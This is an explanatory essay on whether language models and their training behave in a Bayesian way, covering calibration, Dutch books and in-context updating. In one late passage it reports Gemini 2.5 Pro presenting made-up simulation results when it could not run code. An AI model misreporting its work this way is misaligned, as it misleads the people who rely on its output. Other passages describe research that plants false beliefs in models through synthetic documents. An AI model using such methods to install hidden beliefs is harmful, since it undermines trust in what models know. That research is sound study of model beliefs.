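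Some of the evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Training the model Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised its truthfulness on the others from 39 to 74 per cent, although the questions had no facts in common. Training it on false answers lowered the figure to 10 per cent. Training it on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement. Some of the gain may come from the format, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, the same training raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error.

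Joshi and colleagues tested the cause with small transformers trained on equations attributed to invented speakers. Every operator had two meanings, one labelled true and one false. In one version of the data, some speakers used the true meaning for nearly every operator and others used the false one. The network correctly predicted which meaning either kind of speaker would use for an operator that speaker had not used in the training data. In another version, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operators, and the network's predictions showed no clear pattern.

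The researchers chose at random which meaning to call true. In the training data, the truthful speakers were therefore just a group who agreed with one another, indistinguishable from a group who shared the same errors. Simple classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the network's internal values, whoever was speaking. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the speaker, much as a predictor of who says what should. They made both meanings equally easy to compute, so the experiment does not show whether truth has an advantage in real text because it is simpler.

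### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also create contradictions deliberately, by training a finished model on false statements that conflict with what it has learned. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false statement as true, and the researchers train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B this way, one at a time. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

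The researchers wanted to know whether the model merely repeated a fact or treated it as knowledge. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

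Finally, they applied probes, simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones, to the network's internal values. A probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted facts as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they also trained the probe on other implanted facts, so that it could detect any difference between the false ones and genuine knowledge.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Used in related tasks | Survived challenges | Escaped the stricter probe |
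|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | Mostly | All |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Mostly | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly | None |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Often not | None |

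The recent events are the weakest evidence that implanting worked, because the original model already leaned towards many of the false versions. The subtle errors are stronger evidence, since the models used them in new reasoning and defended them in debate. A model given the false fact in its prompt also used it, but often gave it up when challenged. Editing the weights directly, without training on documents, worked poorly on every test.

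The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. Both laws were apparently in the network, and the task determined which one it used. This makes it hard to treat a stored fact as a logical axiom, because a set of axioms can't contain a statement in one context and reject it in another.

Knowledge is also hard to distinguish from role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper, warns that a model trained on implanted facts may only be role-playing, and that checking for a belief is no easier after such training than before. Slocum and colleagues offer some evidence against role-play. When they told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

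More recent work makes the distinction less clear, because a false fact can look like stored knowledge on several tests when the network has only learned to rely on a source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a special tag stating the document's fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of cases after training on 10,000 facts, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. Its activations showed little sign that it registered the fact as false, although it abandoned the fact under pressure more easily than models trained on that one fact. It had learned a general rule for using whatever was in the tag, which resembles learned trust in a reliable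 source.

### Does plausibility act as a prior?

By Bayes' rule, an implausible statement needs more evidence than a plausible one. Evidence from independent documents adds up on a logarithmic scale, so the number of documents needed should grow in proportion to the statement's improbability, measured on the same scale.

Slocum and colleagues found that, as expected, false statements tended to be easier to implant when the model gave them a higher probability before training. The logarithm of that probability correlated with implanting success on five tests, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.64. Implanting the more plausible statements usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped to implant the blatantly false ones.

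The number of documents needed fits Bayes' rule less well. The least plausible statements began with a probability of roughly one in ten trillion, or about 43 bits against them. If 10,000 documents just overcome that, each contributes about 0.004 bits on average. Someone who treated the documents as independent reports, each worth one bit, would need only 43. If a reader instead discounted them heavily because they all repeat one story, thousands of further copies should add almost nothing. Small gradient steps explain more simply why so many documents are needed.

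The apparent credibility of the documents also mattered little. Replacing the people and institutions named in them with famous ones, or removing the names, made no difference. Making the documents more consistent and stating the false fact more directly helped a great deal. This need not conflict with the experiment on reliable tags, where the tag helped to predict the answers. Here all the synthetic documents agreed, so learning whom to trust would not have improved the model's predictions.

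Variety in the training text also mattered, as it did for the invented biographies. After training on paraphrases of a single description, the model could answer direct questions about the fact, but it used the fact widely in reasoning only after training on many different kinds of document. A prior over isolated statements can't explain this difference, because the statement and its plausibility were the same in both cases.

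Training order also complicates the Bayesian interpretation. If the order of the documents carries no information, a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion in any order. In these experiments the false documents always came last, so the network may have learned their claims because later training overwrote earlier learning, not because the documents outweighed the earlier evidence. Researchers could test this by spreading the same documents evenly through the original training. If plausibility acts as a prior and the documents as evidence, the network should learn the same false claims.

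## Whether the implied probabilities are probabilities

The least plausible of the implanted facts began with a probability of about one in ten trillion. That number came from a language model's output, whereas the probabilities in the experiments on random weights came from counting networks. At least five different numbers go by the same name:

- the share of random weight settings that compute a given function
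- the share of training runs that end at that function
- the posterior that Bayes' rule assigns to each setting of the weights
- the probability that a trained network outputs for the next token
- the confidence that a language model states in words, such as "80 per cent"

Whether they deserve the name depends on what one expects of a probability.

### Axioms, frequencies and bets

The least demanding standard is that the numbers satisfy the axioms of probability ("axiom" has its usual mathematical meaning here), which even the shares in a pie chart do. Under these axioms, no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

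A long-run frequency also has to match how often the event happens over many cases. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about 70 of them.

A degree of belief may concern something that happens only once, so we can't measure it by counting cases. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 treated it as a betting price. Someone who believes a statement to degree 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of a person who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets for $1.10 and pay out $1 whichever outcome occurs, so the person is certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss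 a Dutch book, and they call prices coherent if they don't allow one. De Finetti proved that a finite list of prices is coherent if and only if the prices fit some probability distribution.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that coherent probabilities can be inaccurate. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent, for example, is coherent. Coherent numbers also need not be beliefs. The Dutch book argument applies only to someone who would bet at those prices, and the shares in a pie chart add up to 100 per cent without anyone betting on them.

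| Number | Satisfies the axioms | Matches a long-run frequency | Coherent degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random weights | Yes | Yes, over random draws | No, nobody holds it |
| Share of training runs | Yes | Yes, over runs of one procedure | No, nobody holds it |
| Posterior over weights | Yes | Only if the prior describes how the data arose | Only for someone who accepts the prior |
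| Output probability of a token | Yes, for strings of text | Roughly, after pretraining alone | No, it depends on the wording |
| Confidence stated in words | Often not | Varies | Sometimes, within one conversation |

### Chances of a procedure

The first two numbers are genuine chances, since anyone can draw more random weights or train more networks and count again. But the chance is a property of the whole procedure, including the distribution of the starting weights, the optimiser, the batch size and the stopping rule. If a programmer fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches, every run produces the same trained network. One function then has a frequency of 1 and all others 0, even though the architecture and the data haven't changed.

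These chances are not beliefs about the world. Suppose that of 1,000 networks trained in separate runs, 700 classify a photograph as a cat and 300 as a dog, each with an output probability of 0.99. If the runs sample the posterior, a Bayesian would average their predictions and give "cat" a probability of about 0.70. But a user who trains only one network gets 0.99 for one answer or the other, with no sign that 300 or 700 of the other runs would have disagreed.

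Mingard and colleagues find that SGD behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian sampler, but this result describes many runs taken together. Even if the match were perfect, one trained network would be a single draw from the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues had to average 50 SGD networks to get close to the posterior's predictions, and few organisations could afford to train a large language model 50 times.

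The posterior over weights satisfies the axioms of probability by construction. Its probabilities would also be frequencies if nature had drawn a network at random from the prior and used it to label the data, as Wenzel and colleagues did in an artificial problem. Nobody thinks real photographs got their labels that way. The posterior could still describe the beliefs of an ideal reasoner who starts from the prior. But in the same study, random ResNet-20s drawn from the prior put almost every photograph in the same few classes, and nobody who has seen photographs would accept bets at the odds this implies.

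### What tempering changes

A tempered posterior still satisfies the probability axioms, because its probabilities sum to 1 after rescaling, but it does not follow Bayes' rule for the original prior and likelihood. Suppose coin A lands heads 80 per cent of the time and coin B 40 per cent. If someone picks one at random and tosses it once, the probability of heads is 0.6.

| Probability that it is coin A | Bayes' rule | Temperature 1/2 |
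|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After heads | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| After tails | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average of the last two, weighted by their chances | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Under Bayes' rule, the average probability after the toss equals the probability before it. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A reasoner who expected the evidence to raise a probability on average should have raised it already.

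The tempered reasoner breaks this rule, and a bookmaker who knows the temperature can make 2 cents however the coin lands. Before the toss, the bookmaker buys a ticket on coin A from the reasoner for 50 cents and sells the reasoner seven-tenths of a ticket on heads for 42 cents. If the coin lands heads, the bookmaker sells the coin A ticket back for 80 cents and pays out 70 cents on the heads ticket. If it lands tails, the bookmaker sells the coin A ticket back for 10 cents and pays out nothing.

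At a temperature of 1/2, the reasoner in effect counts the toss twice. That would be right if the coin had been tossed twice with the same result, and a sharper likelihood may be right for photographs whose labels several people have checked. Without such a reason, "SGD follows Bayes' rule at temperature T" is a claim about how solutions rank, because a single temperature changes the odds between two solutions but not which is more probable. The cold posteriors that predicted about as well as SGD fit this weaker claim. In the theory of SGD as slowed diffusion, the temperature can differ between regions of weight space, which may change even the ranking.

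### A prior that depends on the language

Simplicity priors of the form 2^(−K) have a different problem, because K depends on the programming language. If an interpreter for each of two languages can be written in the other in 100 bits, then K for any function differs by at most 100 bits between them.

Two functions that both have a complexity of 300 bits in the first language have even prior odds. If the first function takes 200 bits in the second language and the other still takes 300, the odds become 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1. If the other takes 400 bits, the odds become 2^200 to 1. A change of this size could reverse the 91-bit advantage of the repeating pattern 0001.

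*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, a paper on Solomonoff's method, replies that the constant has a reasonable size for reasonable languages. Deciding which languages are reasonable is difficult. One could require a language to have a short interpreter in some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that somebody must then choose the reference language.

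More data reduce the problem. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), for any short sequence and any continuation of it, there is a language in which that continuation is the favoured prediction. As the sequence gets longer, the choice of language stops mattering. One can get the same benefit for a short sequence by putting existing knowledge in front of it. (The guarantee is for prediction only. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe languages that would make an ideal agent with such a prior misbehave drastically.)

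In language models, the rest of the training text could serve as existing knowledge. An ideal predictor that had read a trillion words would therefore make much the same prediction about Alice's grandmother in any reasonable language. The hand calculation with the 15-bit rule leaves out all that text, so this argument doesn't justify it.

Unlike program length, the share of random weights that produce a given function does not depend on a choice of programming language. Once the architecture and the distribution of the weights are chosen, each function has one share. The network takes the place of the programming language, and a "simple" function is one that is common among random networks of this kind. This is a narrower idea than program length, but researchers can measure it.

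### Are the outputs calibrated?

A language model's probabilities for the next token sum to 1 because the last step of the computation rescales them. Multiplying them token by token gives a probability for every possible string of text, so the outputs satisfy the axioms of probability.

But a belief is about what a sentence means, and many strings can share a meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer when someone asks for the capital of France. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled many answers to each question, used another model to group them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time.

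They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated.

Log loss can explain this pattern. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce its loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the network can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. With step-by-step reasoning it often can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it has yet to write. They prove parts of this argument and conjecture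 the rest. Instruction training may not be the only cause of poor calibration, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier tests of instruction-tuned models all used the chat format.

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so we can infer little from it about any one of them. A model that gave every answer 70 per cent confidence and was right 70 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated. The right probability also depends on what the model is predicting. In the example of the town's founding, 0.7 is the right probability that the next text will give the year as 1200, but it may be a poor estimate of the chance that 1200 is correct.

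### Dutch books against language models

The confidence that a model states in words need not satisfy the axioms of probability. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 recent models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They used 100 combinations of stock and day, and asked each of 14 related questions in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and a small change in either direction 0.8167. If a ticket pays $1 when its event happens, a bookmaker could buy tickets on the first two events from the model for a total of 78.33 cents and sell it a ticket on the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bookmaker keeps 3.3 cents.

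The average guaranteed profit per dollar of bets ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

Irrelevant details, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its answers were identical in all five repetitions 95 per cent of the time, so chance variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt.

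Filbry and colleagues found the same pattern with questions about future events. They checked whether three models gave equal probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, whether the probabilities of all the outcomes summed to 1, and whether a broader event got at least as high a probability as a narrower one. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of the cases for almost every model and type of error. When they asked them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

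These models therefore seem to work out a degree of belief when someone asks, rather than look up the same stored one in every conversation. They can make the number agree with earlier numbers that are still in the context. The network's internal values may be more orderly than its answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate how strongly those values support various statements. The estimates were seldom exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments to become so.

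One could also infer a model's beliefs from its actions, which is closer to Ramsey's idea of a bet. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) separates whether a decision-maker acts on its stated probabilities from whether those probabilities are coherent, because it can act on them even if they break the probability axioms.

### The coherence objection

Two statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances must have the same probability, or a bookmaker can profit by buying a ticket on one and selling a ticket on the other. "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" and "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" are two such statements. In the reversal experiment, GPT-3 learned facts like this in one direction only. Critics can therefore say that GPT-3 has no particular degree of belief in such a fact, and that training did not update its beliefs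 by Bayes' rule.

The two token probabilities can differ without breaking any axiom of probability, because the two sentences give the network different text to continue, and many true continuations can follow "Uriah Hawthorne is". The objection therefore fails against the token probabilities themselves, but it succeeds against treating either one as the network's degree of belief in the fact.

Defenders can reply that the standard is too strict for any real reasoner. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the probability axioms require a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit can't meet this requirement, but still has beliefs.

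Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this requirement with a weaker one. They imagine a market with a ticket for every mathematical statement. Each day the reasoner sets the prices, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell. The reasoner passes if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders may use only strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes this as a Dutch book argument with computational limits on the bookmaker.

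Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that passes this test. Its prices become fully coherent in the limit of unlimited time. Long before it can calculate a distant digit of π, it assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the digit is a 7. They also proved that it learns many patterns of this kind faster than deduction can confirm them. They call the algorithm impractical because it wastes resources and may take an extremely long time to become coherent.

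The theory shows that a reasoner can have sensible degrees of belief without being fully coherent, but it helps little with one-way facts. A trader can exploit them by swapping the two names, buying the cheaper statement and selling the more expensive one. Given an endless supply of such facts, this simple strategy would make unlimited profits, so a reasoner that passes the test has to learn the pattern eventually. Training on text provides no such pressure if the text never includes the reversed question. GPT-4 could easily reverse a sentence in its prompt, so limited reasoning power isn't the obstacle.

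The test applies to an endless sequence of prices, so strictly speaking, a finished network can't fail it, and the test can't show that the network has beliefs.

### Updating within a prompt

A language model changes its predictions as it reads a prompt, although its weights stay the same. Researchers often call these changes Bayesian too, but they are separate from learning by SGD. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) say they mean inference about the task in the prompt, not a posterior over the weights.

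A network can learn to make Bayesian inferences even if SGD is not Bayesian. Suppose each training sequence consists of tosses of a single coin, whose bias is drawn from a fixed distribution and not shown to the network. The predictor with the lowest log loss starts with that distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule after every toss. Any training method that gets close to the lowest loss will therefore produce a network that makes nearly the same predictions. The prior here is a real frequency, because whoever made the training data chose how often each bias would occur.

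Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a small transformer on such sequences, with every bias equally probable. They gave it 32 results, 5 ones and 27 zeros, let it continue the sequence many times, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior. With an empty prompt, the same method recovered the prior. Accurate predictions alone would have been weaker evidence, because different posteriors can lead to the same predictions.

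Ordinary language models fit less well. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property on models such as Llama-2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. Suppose a model has been given 50 coin tosses and assigns heads a probability of 0.6. If it then generates 25 more tosses, these add no information about the coin, so its average prediction afterwards should still be 0.6. Most models passed with 25 generated tosses, but failures were more common with 100. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

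Falck and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian learner's would. Tempering can't explain this, because a fixed temperature changes the amount of uncertainty but not the rate at which it shrinks. They concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the violations rule out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much they cost. If Bayes' rule with a known prior gives the right probabilities b for the next item and the model gives q, the model's expected extra loss is

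Σ b log2(b/q)

summed over the possible items. After 256 coin tosses, this was 0.020 bits per toss for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. The second figure is about what it costs to give a fair coin a 56 per cent chance of heads. (Chlon and colleagues had first mixed 1 per cent of an even guess into the predictions.) On this measure the models are close to Bayesian, even though the order of the tosses affects their answers, which it never should.

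The violations may also be temporary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

To test updating on statements in ordinary language, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used examples such as a speaker whose favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The speaker then mentions a preference for social observers. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log odds between the authors should equal

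log [P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)]

The model supplies all of these probabilities, so the test measures only whether they agree with one another. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual changes was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. The correlation rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

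Correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, which were too small in every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.46, so a remark that should have changed the odds by a factor of 8 typically changed them by about 2.6. Noise in the estimated likelihoods also flattens a slope and may explain part of this. Imran and colleagues tested only pretrained models, and they are unsure whether the probability of a phrase is a good measure of belief. A model's stated beliefs may differ from those it represents internally, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same measure separately to stated beliefs and to probes of the network's internal values.

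Newer models do much better when they can reason first. Filbry and colleagues created protein-classification problems, supplied all the probabilities needed to solve them, and let the models choose experiments and update after each result. Without written reasoning, every model did much worse than an exact Bayesian method, which gave the correct class over 30 percentage points more probability on average. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact method. A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but it reported made-up results when it had no way to run code. With code execution, it came close to the right answer.

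These results show that a model can calculate with Bayes' rule, as a statistician can, but not that the model's own predictions, or the training that produced them, follow the rule.

### Volume, frequency and cost in bits

Most of the results about SGD don't depend on calling anything a belief. The experiments on random weights measure volume, and the learning coefficient measures how fast a volume shrinks. McAllester's theorem, which limits the error of a function drawn from the posterior, holds for any distribution over functions that somebody fixes before seeing the data, whether or not that distribution represents anyone's beliefs.

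The comparison between SGD and the posterior becomes a claim that training usually ends at functions that occupy much of the region of weight space that fits the data. The evidence for and against it doesn't change. The predictions about storing and deriving facts become claims about the number of bits required, which still depend on a fixed code but don't require anyone to hold the probabilities as beliefs.

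The justification for Bayes' rule doesn't extend to these implied probabilities. The Dutch book argument explains why a person who bets should update by Bayes' rule, but it gives no reason to expect the functions with the most volume in parameter space to be true. As Skalse argued about singular learning theory, someone still has to show that real problems are of the kind the prior favours.

These numbers also don't measure a network's confidence in a fact. Suppose the training text contains the error "Dora is Bob's mother". Storing it might save 60 bits, and nine out of ten training runs might store it. One of the resulting networks might give "Dora" a probability of 0.99 as the answer to "Who is Bob's mother?" and "Bob" a probability of 0.01 as the answer to "Who is Dora's son?" All four numbers are well defined, but none of them measures the network's confidence that Dora is Bob's mother.
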